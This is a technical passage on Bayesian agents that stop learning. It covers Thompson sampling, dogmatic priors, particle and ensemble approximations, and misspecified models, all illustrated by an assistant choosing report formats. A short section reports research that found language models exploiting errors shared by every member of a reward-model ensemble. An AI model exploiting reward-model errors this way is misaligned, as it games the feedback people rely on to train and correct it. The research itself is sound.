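With Thompson sampling, the assistant instead draws H1 one time in eight, matching its 12.5% probability, and then writes a detailed report even though the expected reward is lower. If H1 is true, the user likes the next three detailed reports with probability 73%. In that case H1 rises to 79% after about 13 reports on average, counting the brief ones in between. If the user dislikes the next detailed report, H1 falls to 2%, and the assistant takes 50 reports on average to try another. It still eventually learns that H1 is true, because the chance of drawing H1 never becomes zero. When H2 is true, each detailed report lowers the expected reward by 0.3.

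### Sellers who stop learning

Well before computer scientists took up the question, economists found that careful planning does not guarantee learning. Rothschild (1974), in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, considered a seller who chooses between two prices without knowing what share of customers would buy at each. The seller discounts future profits and follows the best possible plan, including any experiments with prices. With positive probability, the seller still ends up charging the worse price forever. Two sellers with identical customers can therefore settle on different prices even though both calculated correctly.

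In 1988, Easley and Kiefer described in general terms how such a process can end. The agent's beliefs converge, and all the hypotheses that still have weight predict the same results for its final action. That action must also be the best one for the current period, because an agent that has stopped learning has no reason to give up reward for information. The myopic agent and the planner can thus settle on the same beliefs and actions, though the planner does so less often.

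McLennan showed in 1984, using two possible demand curves that cross, that this can happen even to a seller who can charge any price, although almost every price reveals something. Suppose a customer buys at price $p$, in dollars, with probability $1.2 - 0.07p$ under the steep curve and $0.8 - 0.03p$ under the flat one. The best prices are \$8.57 and \$13.33, respectively. At \$10 both curves predict that half the customers buy. A myopic seller who gives the two curves even odds works with their average, $1 - 0.05p$, for which the best price is exactly \$10. Whether or not a customer buys at that price, the odds stay even, so the seller keeps charging \$10 and never learns which curve is right.

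The seller can get stuck even without starting at exactly even odds. Suppose the steep curve is true, and the seller initially gives it a probability of 40%. The myopic price is then \$10.43, where the curves differ by less than two percentage points, and each customer moves the probability by less than one point. As the probability approaches 50%, the price approaches \$10 and the steps shrink, so the probability never passes 50%. It can't fall to zero either, because of the guarantee for the true hypothesis. Beliefs must converge, and they can settle only where the seller stops learning, at 0%, 50% or 100%. The seller therefore ends up at 50% and \$10 with certainty, and loses about 14 cents per customer, or 3% of revenue.

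Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi (2010), in *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies*, analysed this kind of market. They found that the myopic Bayesian policy, variants of which are common in financial services, can lead to incomplete learning and poor profits, but that a small change can fix this. The seller still chooses the myopic price, but must stay away from prices at which the two models are hard to tell apart. In the example, this would mean banning prices between \$9.50 and \$10.50. Every price the seller charges then helps to distinguish the models, even though the seller doesn't plan experiments. Under one further assumption, the total expected loss compared with a seller who knows the demand stays below a constant, however many customers arrive.

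A broad prior does not replace such a rule. Banihashem and colleagues, cited by Slivkins and colleagues, proved that the greedy Bayesian agent can fail even if its prior gives some probability density to every possible combination of average rewards.

### Dogmatic priors

The planner in the assistant's problem could avoid most lock-in by being patient, but Leike and Hutter (2015) showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that with some priors, no amount of patience helps. They studied AIXI, an idealised agent that Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI gives every computable environment a positive prior probability, so it satisfies realizability in any computable world. It updates by Bayes' rule and takes the action with the highest expected discounted reward. This makes it Bayes-optimal, meaning that no other policy has a higher expected reward under its prior.

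Their construction can make such an agent follow almost any policy $\pi$, sensible or not. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, gives a version that goes as follows:

1. Take an ordinary prior over environments, with rewards between 0 and 1.
2. Give each environment a twin. The twin behaves identically as long as the agent follows $\pi$, but after the first departure from $\pi$ it pays a reward of zero forever.
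3. Choose a small number $\varepsilon$. Shift a share $1-\varepsilon$ of each environment's prior probability to its twin.

While the agent follows $\pi$, an environment and its twin predict the same observations, so no data can change their relative probabilities. A departure leads to zero reward with probability $1-\varepsilon$, and in the best case to a reward of 1 otherwise. Its value is therefore at most

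$$\varepsilon \times 1 + (1-\varepsilon) \times 0 = \varepsilon.$$

If the expected value of $\pi$, averaged per step, is above $\varepsilon$, following $\pi$ is the only optimal choice. Leike and Hutter call this prior dogmatic.

Let $\pi$ be the policy of always writing brief reports and let $\varepsilon$ be 5%. The assistant expects to satisfy the user with 60% of brief reports. It is 95% sure that after a single detailed report the user will never be satisfied again. It assigns the remaining 5% probability to ordinary environments, in which detailed reports may well be better, but that probability is too low to make it try one.

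Less extreme beliefs have the same effect. Suppose the assistant gives a probability of 34% to this permanent punishment and 66% to H1. Switching to detailed reports then has an expected value of $0.66 \times 0.9 = 0.594$ per round, slightly less than the 0.6 from brief ones, so the assistant never switches, even if H1 is true. The discount factor doesn't affect the comparison because the feared loss would last as long as the possible gain.

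The same construction can keep a Bayes-optimal agent on a poor option in a bandit problem or in a loop of states, as long as the rewards there don't fall too close to zero. In one of Leike and Hutter's cases, the agent earns a reward for each bit of a sequence it predicts correctly. With a dogmatic prior, it may get only every third bit right, which is worse than random guessing. As in closed-loop identification, the agent still learns to predict accurately what happens under its own policy, but it keeps its prior beliefs about everything else.

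The construction starts from a policy and builds a prior to protect it, so it doesn't show that ordinary priors cause this behaviour. Leike and Hutter regard the dogmatic priors as unnatural, but they are hard to exclude by a formal rule. AIXI's prior depends on a choice of programming language, since environments with shorter programs get more weight. Requiring that programs in a standard language have short translations into the chosen one wouldn't exclude the dogmatic prior, because for $\varepsilon = 5\%$ the translation into its language adds only five bits. Orseau had already shown that AIXI doesn't learn to act optimally in all computable environments.

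Bayes-optimal agents do better if their hypotheses rule out permanent punishment. Leike and Hutter give the example of ergodic Markov decision processes, in which the agent always gets back to every state. If the agent also looks further and further ahead as time passes, its policy becomes as good as the optimal one.

Bayesian agents that learn about one another face a similar problem. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) prove in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* that such agents come to predict each other correctly if the truth is among their hypotheses. Each agent's behaviour then becomes nearly the best response to its own beliefs. Those beliefs match what happens, but they may still be wrong about what would happen if an agent acted differently.

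### Thompson sampling in general environments

A dogmatic prior influences an agent less if the agent samples environments from its posterior. With $\varepsilon = 5\%$, a Thompson-sampling assistant draws an ordinary environment about once in twenty draws and then does whatever is optimal there, which may include writing a detailed report. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) turns this observation into a theorem. The agent has a countable list of environments that includes the true one. These environments may depend on the whole history, hide part of their state, and contain dead ends. The agent draws an environment, follows its optimal policy for one effective horizon (a period long enough to contain nearly all of the remaining discounted reward), and then draws again.

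For every environment $\mu$ on the list, they prove that

$$\mathbb{E}\big[V^*_\mu(h_t) - V^{\mathrm{TS}}_\mu(h_t)\big] \to 0,$$

where $h_t$ is the history so far, $V^*_\mu$ is the highest value that any policy could achieve from that point, and $V^{\mathrm{TS}}_\mu$ is the value that Thompson sampling achieves. No prior that gives the truth a positive weight can prevent this, but a bad one can make it very slow.

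The proof starts from the guarantee that the truth keeps its weight. The agent therefore never stops drawing the true environment and following its optimal policy from time to time. The same holds for every other environment that keeps its weight. These survivors must predict the results of all the policies that the agent still follows, or the data would eliminate them. Let $\rho$ be a survivor, with optimal policy $\pi_\rho$, and let $\pi_\mu$ be optimal in the true environment. Then

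$$V_\mu(\pi_\mu) \approx V_\rho(\pi_\mu) \le V_\rho(\pi_\rho) \approx V_\mu(\pi_\rho).$$

So the policy of a surviving hypothesis earns almost as much reward in the real world as the best policy does. Only the last step applies to a greedy agent, because it tests a model only under that model's own policy. With Thompson sampling the first step applies too, and a decoy fails that step. H2 is right about brief reports but wrong about the detailed reports that the assistant writes whenever it draws H1.

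The convergence is only in mean, so the agent can still make infinitely many mistakes even though the probability of a substantial loss goes to zero. Leike and colleagues describe an environment in which the agent can collect half a point at every step or spend time checking a path that leads nowhere. Under the $k$-th alternative hypothesis, the path opens after step $k$ and leads to higher rewards. Each check rules out the hypotheses under which the path would already be open, but infinitely many remain. The agent therefore keeps checking forever, at longer and longer intervals, and loses a little reward each time.

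The theorem also measures the loss from the agent's present situation. If the agent has ruined its prospects, every policy is equally poor from there, and the agent counts as optimal. For regret to grow sublinearly, Leike and colleagues have to assume that mistakes are recoverable:

$$\sup_\pi \Big| \mathbb{E}^{\pi_\mu}\big[V^*_\mu(h_t)\big] - \mathbb{E}^{\pi}\big[V^*_\mu(h_t)\big] \Big| \to 0.$$

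The superscripts show which policy produced the history. One agent has behaved optimally up to step $t$, and the other has followed the worst possible policy. The condition requires that, if both behave optimally from then on, the difference in their prospects vanishes as $t$ grows. The assistant's problem satisfies this condition because past reports don't affect the user's later reactions. The dogmatic assistant fears a world that violates the condition, and Thompson sampling would eventually test whether those fears are true.

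The regret theorem also requires a discount function whose weights on future rewards stay positive and decrease steadily, and whose effective horizon grows more slowly than time. A constant discount factor meets these requirements, but its horizon never grows, so the agent would have to recover from mistakes faster and faster. If the horizon grows without limit, every finite-state environment in which the agent can always find its way back is recoverable. Neither theorem gives a rate of convergence.

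Leike and colleagues also give a case in which Thompson sampling does much worse than a Bayes-optimal agent for a long time. One option always pays $1-\varepsilon$. Among $n$ others, one pays 1 and the rest pay nothing. Thompson sampling draws one of the $n$ possible worlds, tries the best option in that world, and goes through about half of the worlds before it finds the right one. A Bayes-optimal agent that discounts the future enough takes the safe option forever and never learns which option is best. With $n = 100$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the safe agent loses 1 point in the first hundred rounds and Thompson sampling loses about 50. The safe agent's total loss matches Thompson sampling's only after about 5,000 rounds.

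### Regret in Markov decision processes

Finite-time guarantees require more structure. In a Markov decision process, rewards and the next state depend only on the current state and action. Strens proposed in 2000 that an agent in such a process should apply Thompson sampling, also known as posterior sampling, to complete models. Osband, Van Roy and Russo (2013), in *(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling*, analysed this method for tasks that consist of repeated episodes, with a new draw at the start of each. With $S$ states, $A$ actions and episodes of $\tau$ steps, they proved that the expected regret after $T$ steps is

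$$O\big(\tau S\sqrt{A T \log(SAT)}\big)$$

for any prior, if the true environment is itself a random draw from that prior.

The proof depends on a simple symmetry. Given the data so far, the true model and the drawn model have the same probability distribution. The best reward achievable in the true model therefore has the same expected value as the best reward achievable in the drawn one. The expected regret then equals the gap between the reward that the drawn model predicts for its own policy and the reward that this policy really earns. Here is the calculation for the assistant when H1 stands at 12.5%:

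| Hypothesis drawn | Probability | Predicted satisfaction | Expected satisfaction under the posterior | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H1 | 1/8 | 0.9 | 0.375 | 0.525 |
| H2 | 7/8 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |

The average gap, which is also the expected regret per report, is 0.066. All of it comes from rounds when the assistant writes a detailed report, which gives it data on exactly the question it is unsure about. A large loss can occur only if the drawn model predicts the results of its own policy badly, and such errors can't last because the agent observes those results.

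The myopic assistant's expected regret in the next round is lower, at 0.0375. But it predicts 60% satisfaction and gets 60%, so its expected regret never falls, however much data it collects.

The bound applies to Bayesian regret, which is expected regret averaged over the prior, and the actual environment may be one that the agent thought unlikely. Expected regret is nonnegative in every environment, so in an environment with prior probability $w$ it is at most $1/w$ times the bound. For the florist's responsive market, which has a prior probability of 2%, this is a factor of 50. The factor does not change the growth rate, so regret in that environment still becomes negligible compared with $T$.

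For more than a decade, it was unclear whether posterior sampling could match the best rate available to any algorithm without further assumptions. Goo and Hong (2026), in *Minimax-Optimality of Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning*, prove that it does. For $K$ episodes of $H$ steps each, the leading term of the Bayesian regret is at most of order

$$\sqrt{S A H^3 K},$$

apart from logarithmic factors. This matches the known lower bound for problems in which the rules may change from step to step within an episode. In the older bound, $S$ stands outside the square root, so with 100 states the new one is smaller by a factor of ten, constants aside. A further term, of order $S^2AH^2$, matters only in the early episodes.

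Earlier results came close to this rate only with priors that treat different parts of the environment as independent. Goo and Hong allow any dependence between the parts, so an observation in one state can change the agent's beliefs about every other state. The prior may be dogmatic, although in this setting a punishment can last only until the end of the episode. The theorem requires exact draws from the posterior and an exactly optimal policy for each drawn model. Goo and Hong acknowledge that exact inference may be difficult for a general prior, and the bound doesn't automatically apply to an agent that samples from an approximation.

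## Do particles, ensembles and other approximations give the same protection?

Thompson sampling avoids lock-in because the true hypothesis always keeps some probability and the agent samples it with that probability. Most agents with large models can't compute the exact posterior, so they have to approximate it. An approximation may drop the true hypothesis, or cause the agent to sample it too rarely or too often, even if the approximation is accurate by a standard measure.

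### Particles

A particle approximation replaces the posterior with a list of $N$ hypotheses, called particles, usually drawn at random from the prior and given equal weights. After each outcome, the agent reweights the particles by Bayes' rule. If the true hypothesis is on the list, the guarantee from exact inference still holds, with $1/N$ as the prior probability of the true hypothesis. But when the unknown quantities are continuous, the list almost never contains the exact truth.

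Suppose the user likes 90% of detailed reports, and the two nearest particles predict 88% and 80%. Each detailed report favours the 88% particle by 0.035 nats on average, so after 400 of them the 80% particle has about a millionth of the 88% particle's weight. The approximation then puts almost all its weight on a model that is still wrong. Reweighting can't create a particle at 90%, however much data the assistant collects. The list is also less likely to include a good particle when there are more unknowns. If there are ten formats, particles are drawn uniformly, and no true rate is close to 0 or 100%, the chance that a given particle is within ten percentage points of the truth for every format is $0.2^{10}$, or about one in ten million.

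Particle filters, which apply this method to track changing quantities, also resample. They draw $N$ particles from the current list with replacement, in proportion to the weights, then make the weights equal again. This works well for a moving object, because copies of a particle spread out as the filter simulates the movement. Copies of a fixed parameter stay identical, so the number of distinct hypotheses can fall but never rise. Even if all the weights are equal, one resampling drops about 37% of a large list by chance. After about 2,000 resamplings, a list of 1,000 shrinks to copies of a single particle, even if no evidence favours it.

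Resampling can also eliminate the true hypothesis, H1, and no later reaction can bring it back. After one disliked detailed report, the assistant gives H1 a probability of 12.5%. If it then resamples ten particles, H1 disappears with probability $(7/8)^{10}$, or 26%. With 100 particles the risk is negligible. But if the assistant resamples after a second dislike, when H1 has a probability of 2%, the risk is 13% even with 100 particles.

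### Which particles survive

*Regenerative Particle Thompson Sampling* (Zhou, Hajek and colleagues, 2024) studies Thompson sampling with a fixed list of particles and no resampling, without assuming that the truth is on the list.

With two actions, a particle's success depends on how often the agent takes each of them. If the share of action 1 is $r$, the weight of particle $i$ after $t$ rounds is roughly proportional to $e^{-tD_i(r)}$, where

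$$D_i(r) = r\,\mathrm{KL}_1(i) + (1-r)\,\mathrm{KL}_2(i)$$

and $\mathrm{KL}_a(i)$ is the KL divergence between the true outcomes of action $a$ and those that the particle predicts. The particle with the smallest $D_i(r)$ gains weight, but this changes how often the agent takes each action, and so changes $r$. Two pairs of particles for the assistant lead to very different results:

| | Satisfied with brief reports | Satisfied with detailed reports | Recommended format |
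|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 60% | 90% | Detailed |
| Particle A | 50% | 85% | Detailed |
| Particle B | 60% | 30% | Brief |
| Particle C | 62% | 99% | Detailed |
| Particle D | 92% | 88% | Brief |

If the list contains only A and B, each predicts the results of its own recommended format better than the other does, so drawing either one tends to produce evidence for it. Zhou and colleagues call this a self-reinforcing pair, and prove that one of the two particles eventually takes all the weight, though which one depends on chance. When A's weight is below about 2.5%, the evidence favors B on average. The assistant can therefore lock into brief reports even though it uses Thompson sampling and has a particle that recommends the right format. A has no guaranteed minimum weight because it isn't exactly true.

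C and D do the opposite, because each better predicts the results of the format that the other recommends. Detailed reports produce evidence for D and brief ones produce evidence for C, so neither particle comes to dominate. The share of detailed reports converges to 73%, and the assistant keeps switching formats, losing about 0.08 satisfied reactions per report indefinitely.

Using more particles helps, but most of them soon become useless. Zhou and colleagues prove that with $K$ unrelated actions, rewards of 0 or 1 and randomly drawn particles, at most $K$ particles can keep a lasting share of the weight, assuming that the weights settle into a regular long-run pattern. For two actions, they also propose creating particles by pairing every value for one action with every value for the other. If an unproved conjecture about which particles survive is correct, the probability of long-run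 failure with this method is at most $2e^{-\Delta\sqrt N/2}$ for large $N$, where $N$ is the number of particles and $\Delta$ is the difference between the true success rates. For the assistant, 50 random values per format give 2,500 particles and a bound of 0.1%. With ten formats, the same method would need about $10^{17}$ particles.

### Making new particles

The regenerative version replaces particles that have lost nearly all their weight. With the typical settings of Zhou and colleagues, this happens once the lowest-weighted 80% of particles have a combined weight of at most 0.1%. The algorithm deletes these particles and draws the same number of new ones from a normal distribution centred on the weighted average of all the old particles. To set the distribution's variance, it calculates the weighted variance of each parameter and averages the results. The new particles together receive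 1% of the weight.

In simulations, the regenerative version had lower regret than the fixed list in bandits with 10 and 100 actions, and in a problem where the agent picked five of 100 options at a time and observed only the best result. But in a simulated mobile network, the advantage wasn't obvious with 100 particles per component, and both methods did badly with ten. There is no theorem for the regenerative version.

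New particles near a good survivor improve its accuracy, which probably explains much of the gain. They help less if the survivor is a decoy. Suppose H2 has 99.9% of the weight and the other particles are spread evenly over all possible rates. The new particles then have a standard deviation of only about one percentage point around H2. A particle would favor detailed reports only if its prediction for them were above 60%. H2's prediction is 30%, and the difference is far too large to cover in one regeneration.

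### An accurate posterior that explores badly

Approximations other than short lists can also cause trouble. *Thompson Sampling with Approximate Inference* (Phan, Abbasi-Yadkori and Domke, 2019) simulated two actions with average rewards of 0.6 and 0.5. The prior favoured the worse action, with a mean of 0.9 for it and 0.1 for the better one, and a standard deviation of 0.5 for each. One approximation kept the posterior means but multiplied the standard deviations by 4.5, and another multiplied them by 0.3. Both had higher regret over 100 rounds than exact Thompson sampling.

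In the first round, the agent tries the better action with probability 13% under the exact posterior, 40% under the wide approximation and 0.008% under the narrow one. Even after the agent has learned that the worse action gives a reward of about 0.5, under the narrow approximation it tries the better one only about 0.4% of the time. It then takes around 260 rounds on average to try the better action for the first time, well beyond the end of the simulation. Under the wide approximation, the agent finds the better action easily but keeps trying the worse one too often.

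Phan and colleagues also tested whether the damage came from the choice of actions or from the data those choices produced. The narrow approximation had much lower regret when exact Thompson sampling collected the data. But when the narrow approximation collected the data, choosing actions with an exact sampler helped little. The wide approximation learned as well as exact sampling.

Their theorems measure the error of an approximation $Q$ to the posterior $\Pi$ by the α-divergence,

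$$D_\alpha(\Pi, Q) = \frac{1 - \int \pi(m)^\alpha\, q(m)^{1-\alpha}\,dm}{\alpha(1-\alpha)},$$

where $\pi$ and $q$ are the densities and $m$ is the vector of average rewards. It approaches $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,\Pi)$ as $\alpha \to 0$ and $\mathrm{KL}(\Pi\,\|\,Q)$ as $\alpha \to 1$. With a small $\alpha$, an approximation can leave out hypotheses at little cost, while a large $\alpha$ makes omissions expensive.

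Suppose the assistant gives H1 a probability of 12.5%, but approximates its posterior by putting everything on H2. This is just the MAP estimate. Its error is

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,\Pi) = \ln\frac{1}{0.875} \approx 0.13 \text{ nats}.$$

If H1 had a probability of 2%, the error would be only 0.02 nats. The assistant would then write brief reports, which leave both the posterior and the error unchanged. So a point estimate can remain a good approximation by this measure forever while preventing all further learning. The divergence in the other direction, $\mathrm{KL}(\Pi\,\|\,Q)$, is infinite because $Q$ gives zero probability to a hypothesis that has positive probability under the posterior.

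Phan and colleagues prove that this mechanism can occur for every $\alpha < 1$. For any error limit, however small, there are some priors for which an approximation within the limit makes the agent always choose the worse action. Such a prior must give the worse action a high enough probability of being best, and that action's results must not reveal how the two actions compare.

For every $\alpha > 0$, a different construction makes the agent explore too much by moving a small share of the probability from hypotheses under which the better action is best to the others. At $\alpha = 1$, an error limit of 0.01 nats still means the agent can choose the worse action at least 1% of the time. This can happen even if the exact posterior puts almost all its probability on the truth, because the agent samples from the approximation instead. Both constructions lead to linear regret, but only the approximation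 that leaves out the better action locks the agent in.

### Adding a little random exploration

An agent that explores too little can add random actions with a slowly shrinking probability, such as $1/t$ in round $t$, the same remedy that works for a point estimate. Phan and colleagues prove that regret then grows sublinearly for any constant error limit, however large, as long as $\alpha \le 0$. The proof covers independent normal priors with normal rewards, and certain bounded families of rewards with a prior density positive everywhere.

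The random actions make the exact posterior converge on the best action. If the approximation still gave a fixed probability to another action while the exact posterior's probability for that action went to zero, $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,\Pi)$ would grow to infinity and exceed the limit. So the approximation has to converge too.

It may do so very slowly, and the theorem gives no rate. Suppose the error limit is 2 nats. When the exact probability that brief reports are better has fallen to one in a million, the approximation may still choose them 18% of the time. At one in a trillion, it may choose them 8% of the time.

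| Range of $\alpha$ | What a constant error limit still allows | Does vanishing random exploration guarantee sublinear regret? |
|---|---|---|
| $\alpha \le 0$ | Too little exploration | Yes, under the conditions above |
| $0 < \alpha < 1$ | Too little or too much | No |
| $\alpha \ge 1$ | Too much exploration | No |

A "no" means an error limit of this kind isn't enough for a guarantee, although a particular method may still do well. In simulations with 50 actions, adding random exploration reduced the regret of two common approximations that explored too little.

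### Errors that shrink

A more direct remedy is to make the approximation more accurate as data accumulate. Mazumdar, Pacchiano and colleagues (2020), in *On Thompson Sampling with Langevin Algorithms*, use a counterexample to show how fast the error must fall. Two actions have average rewards of 1 and 0. For the worse action, the agent normally samples from the exact posterior, but with probability $n^{-c}$ it gets the value 2 instead, where $n$ is the number of times it has tried that action. A sample of 2 almost always beats the better action's sample, which is usually close to 1. Since $n$ is smaller than the number of rounds $t$, the chance of a mistake in round $t$ is at least about $t^{-c}$. For $c < 1$, regret is therefore at least of order

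$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} t^{-c} \approx \frac{T^{1-c}}{1-c}.$$

A constant error ($c = 0$) gives linear regret. With $c = 1/2$, the sum is about 2,000 after a million rounds. With $c = 1$, it grows only logarithmically and reaches about 14. Extra random actions wouldn't help here, because the agent already explores too much.

Langevin algorithms can reach the logarithmic rate. They produce a sample by repeatedly moving the parameters towards higher posterior probability and adding random noise. Mazumdar and colleagues start each round from the last sample and take smaller steps as data accumulate. The posterior changes little between rounds, so a constant number of steps per round is enough. One version also needs only a constant number of stored observations per step.

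They also add Gaussian noise to the final sample to widen the distribution. After a few unlucky results, the estimate for the best action may be so low that the agent would rarely choose it again if the distribution were narrow. Their guarantee of logarithmic regret requires separate parameters for each action and, roughly, a posterior with a single peak. It doesn't cover mixture models like those in which EM gets stuck, where a Langevin sampler might also stay near one peak for a long time.

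### How large an ensemble has to be

An ensemble is a set of models that the agent trains separately. In ensemble sampling (Lu and Van Roy, 2017, *Ensemble Sampling*), each model starts from its own draw from the prior. The agent adds different random noise to its observations for each model, so that the models' predictions continue to differ. In each round it picks one model at random and acts as if that model were true. In suitable linear problems with normal noise, the models would be independent draws from the posterior if the actions were fixed in advance. But the agent uses the models to choose its actions, so each model can influence the data on which all of them train.

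A small ensemble may contain no model that recommends the right action. If each member independently favours H1 with probability 12.5%, all members of a ten-member ensemble favour H2 with probability 26%. With 50 members, this probability is 0.1%. When every member favours H2, the agent writes only brief reports. The reactions to these reports are uninformative, so adding noise to them can't change any member's preference.

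Lu and Van Roy argued that the ensemble need only grow logarithmically with the number of rounds $T$. For $K$ separate actions, Phan and colleagues restate the required size as

$$M \ge \frac{2K}{\varepsilon^2}\log\frac{2KT}{\varepsilon^2\delta}.$$

The regret may then exceed that of exact Thompson sampling by up to $(\varepsilon+\delta)\Delta T$, where $\Delta$ is now the gap between the best and the worst action. For two actions, 1,000 rounds, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.01$, this bound requires about 7,000 models and still allows an extra loss of 11% of the gap per round. Because the extra term grows linearly with $T$, the bound doesn't rule out lock-in.

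Later work gives much better guarantees for linear bandits with $d$ features. *An Analysis of Ensemble Sampling* (2022) bounds the Bayesian regret by the exact Thompson sampling bound plus a term that depends on the number of actions. *Ensemble sampling for linear bandits* (2023) claims the first useful and rigorous analysis of this problem. It proves that a slightly modified algorithm with an ensemble of order $d\log T$ has regret of order at most $(d\log T)^{5/2}\sqrt T$. *Sharp analysis of linear ensemble sampling* (2026) reduces this bound to $d^{3/2}\sqrt T$, up to logarithmic factors, which matches the known rate for Thompson sampling.

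*Linear Ensemble Sampling with Smaller Ensembles* (2026) reduces the required ensemble size to the order of $d\log d + d\log\log T$. Its algorithm occasionally refreshes the ensemble but keeps all earlier observations. With ten features and a million rounds, and ignoring constants, the required size falls from about 138 models to 49. The known lower bound is of order $d$, or 10. A modest ensemble can therefore protect the agent from lock-in in linear problems, but these proofs do not extend to neural networks.

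### When the whole ensemble makes the same mistake

Developers also train ensembles of reward models on people's judgments. They can score each response by the ensemble's average or lowest score, so that a language model gains less by exploiting one reward model's error. This works only if the reward models make different errors. If each of five reward models overrates a bad response with probability 10%, and the errors are independent, all five do so once in 100,000 cases. If the error comes from something they share, all five can overrate the response in 10% of cases.

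Averaging has the same limitation. If each model's error has mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$, and any two errors have correlation $\rho$, the variance of the average over $M$ models is

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{M}\right).$$

If the models' errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, averaging even infinitely many models leaves half the variance of a single model's error. Training the models on the same judgments creates such correlations. If the people who compared responses preferred confident answers regardless of accuracy, every model may learn this preference, and their agreement is then weak evidence that they are right.

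*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein et al., 2023) found that ensembles of reward models did better than single reward models, especially when the members came from separate pretraining runs rather than only separate fine-tuning runs. But language models still exploited errors that all the members shared. Adding members doesn't solve this, though new judgments of the responses that exploit those errors could.

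### A posterior over types with one guess inside each

Some agents combine a posterior with point estimates. The agent that Albrecht and Stone (2017) describe in *Reasoning about Hypothetical Agent Behaviours and their Parameters* has to cooperate with another agent it doesn't know. It keeps a probability for each type of behaviour that the other agent might have, but only a single estimate of each type's parameters. When it observes an action $a$, it updates the estimates $\hat p_\theta$ for some or all of the types $\theta$, and then the probabilities:

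$$P(\theta) \leftarrow \frac{P(\theta)\,P(a \mid \theta, \hat p_\theta)}{\sum_{\theta'} P(\theta')\,P(a \mid \theta', \hat p_{\theta'})}.$$

A wrong parameter estimate can make an observer permanently rule out another agent's true type. Suppose the other agent usually takes the action with the higher estimated payoff, but picks one of its two actions at random half the time. It then takes the action with the lower estimated payoff 25% of the time. If the observer includes the right type among its candidates but estimates the rate of random choices at zero, it considers such an action impossible under that type. The first time it sees one, it sets the true type's probability to zero. This happens within ten actions with probability 94% if the estimate doesn't change. Learning the correct rate later doesn't restore the type, because each update multiplies its probability of zero by a likelihood.

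Albrecht and Stone prevent this by replacing zero probabilities with small positive ones. Suppose the observer uses 0.001, and a rival type gives each of the two actions probability 0.5. One surprising action then reduces the odds of the true type by a factor of 500, or 6.2 nats. Once the estimate is correct, each action favours the true type by 0.13 nats on average, so recovery takes about 48 actions. The agent could recover faster by recalculating the probabilities of all past actions with the new parameters, but the update keeps the old likelihoods, much as online EM keeps old inferences about hidden variables.

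Updating the parameters of only a few types after each observation saves computation but creates a further risk. If the agent always chose the most probable types, a true type with a bad early estimate would stay improbable, and its estimate would never improve. Albrecht and Stone therefore suggest drawing the types at random according to their probabilities, or choosing them with a bandit algorithm that favours types whose estimates are still changing. In their experiments, in which simulated agents had to work together to collect items, updating one type per observation was often enough for good performance.

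## What happens when the truth is not among the hypotheses?

The guarantees for the full posterior depend on realizability, the assumption that the truth is among the hypotheses. If that assumption fails, an assistant can explore diligently, apply Bayes' rule exactly, and still become confident in a model that leads it to choose the wrong format.

Suppose both of its hypotheses are wrong about detailed reports:

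| | Satisfied with brief reports | Satisfied with detailed reports | Recommended format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 60% | 75% | Detailed |
| H1 | 60% | 99% | Detailed |
| H2 | 60% | 30% | Brief |

H1 is too optimistic, but it recommends the right format. A satisfied reaction to a detailed report multiplies the odds in favour of H1 by 3.3. A dissatisfied one multiplies the odds in favour of H2 by 70, because H1 gave it a probability of only 1%. The user dislikes one detailed report in four, so each detailed report favours H2 by an average of

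$$0.75 \ln\frac{0.30}{0.99} + 0.25 \ln\frac{0.70}{0.01} \approx 0.17 \text{ nats}.$$

After fifty detailed reports, H2 leads by an average of 8.3 nats, or odds of about 4,000 to 1. The assistant then switches to brief reports and loses 0.15 satisfied reactions per report. It learns nothing more, because both hypotheses make correct predictions for brief reports.

Individual runs vary a lot. The odds for H2 are 63,000 to 1 if the user dislikes 13 of the 50 reports, and 270 to 1 if the user dislikes 12. H1 is ahead if the user dislikes ten or fewer, which happens in 26% of runs. But further exploration makes the wrong conclusion more likely. H2 leads in 74% of runs after 50 detailed reports, in 86% after 200 and in 99% after 1,000.

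Thompson sampling doesn't help either. Whenever the assistant draws H1, it writes a detailed report that on average counts against H1, so it draws H1 less and less often and the probability of H1 goes to zero. A greedy assistant got stuck in 22% of cases when H1 was true, but here it always gets stuck, because it writes detailed reports only while H1 is ahead, and those reports lower H1's probability until it falls behind.

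### The closest hypothesis wins

The posterior concentrates on H2 because H2 is closer to the truth in KL divergence, at 0.43 nats per detailed report compared with 0.60 for H1. Berk (1966) proved the general result for data that the agent cannot influence in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*. The posterior concentrates on the hypotheses with the smallest KL divergence from the truth, whether or not any of them is true.

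Esponda and Pouzo (2026), in *Learning and Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, also give a rate. Let $C$ be a closed set of hypotheses that contains none of the closest ones, and let $\rho_C$ be the difference in KL divergence between the best hypothesis in $C$ and the best overall. Then

$$P(C \mid \text{data}) \le L\,e^{-t(\rho_C - o(1))},$$

where $L$ is a constant and $o(1)$ is a random term that goes to zero. The proof uses the law of large numbers: the average log-likelihood advantage of the truth over each hypothesis approaches the KL divergence, so the posterior odds between two hypotheses grow or shrink exponentially. The result requires some regularity, including a prior that gives positive probability to every neighbourhood of the closest hypotheses. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, extended it to models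 with infinitely many parameters.

If two hypotheses are equally close to the truth, the posterior may never settle. Esponda and Pouzo describe Berk's example of a fair coin and an agent who considers only biases of 25% and 75%. Each toss multiplies or divides the odds by three, so the log-odds follow a random walk without drift. After 10,000 tosses, the numbers of heads and tails typically differ by about 100. The agent then gives odds of $3^{100}$, or about $5 \times 10^{47}$ to one, in favour of one of two equally wrong biases. Later it becomes just as confident in the other, and it keeps switching between them forever.

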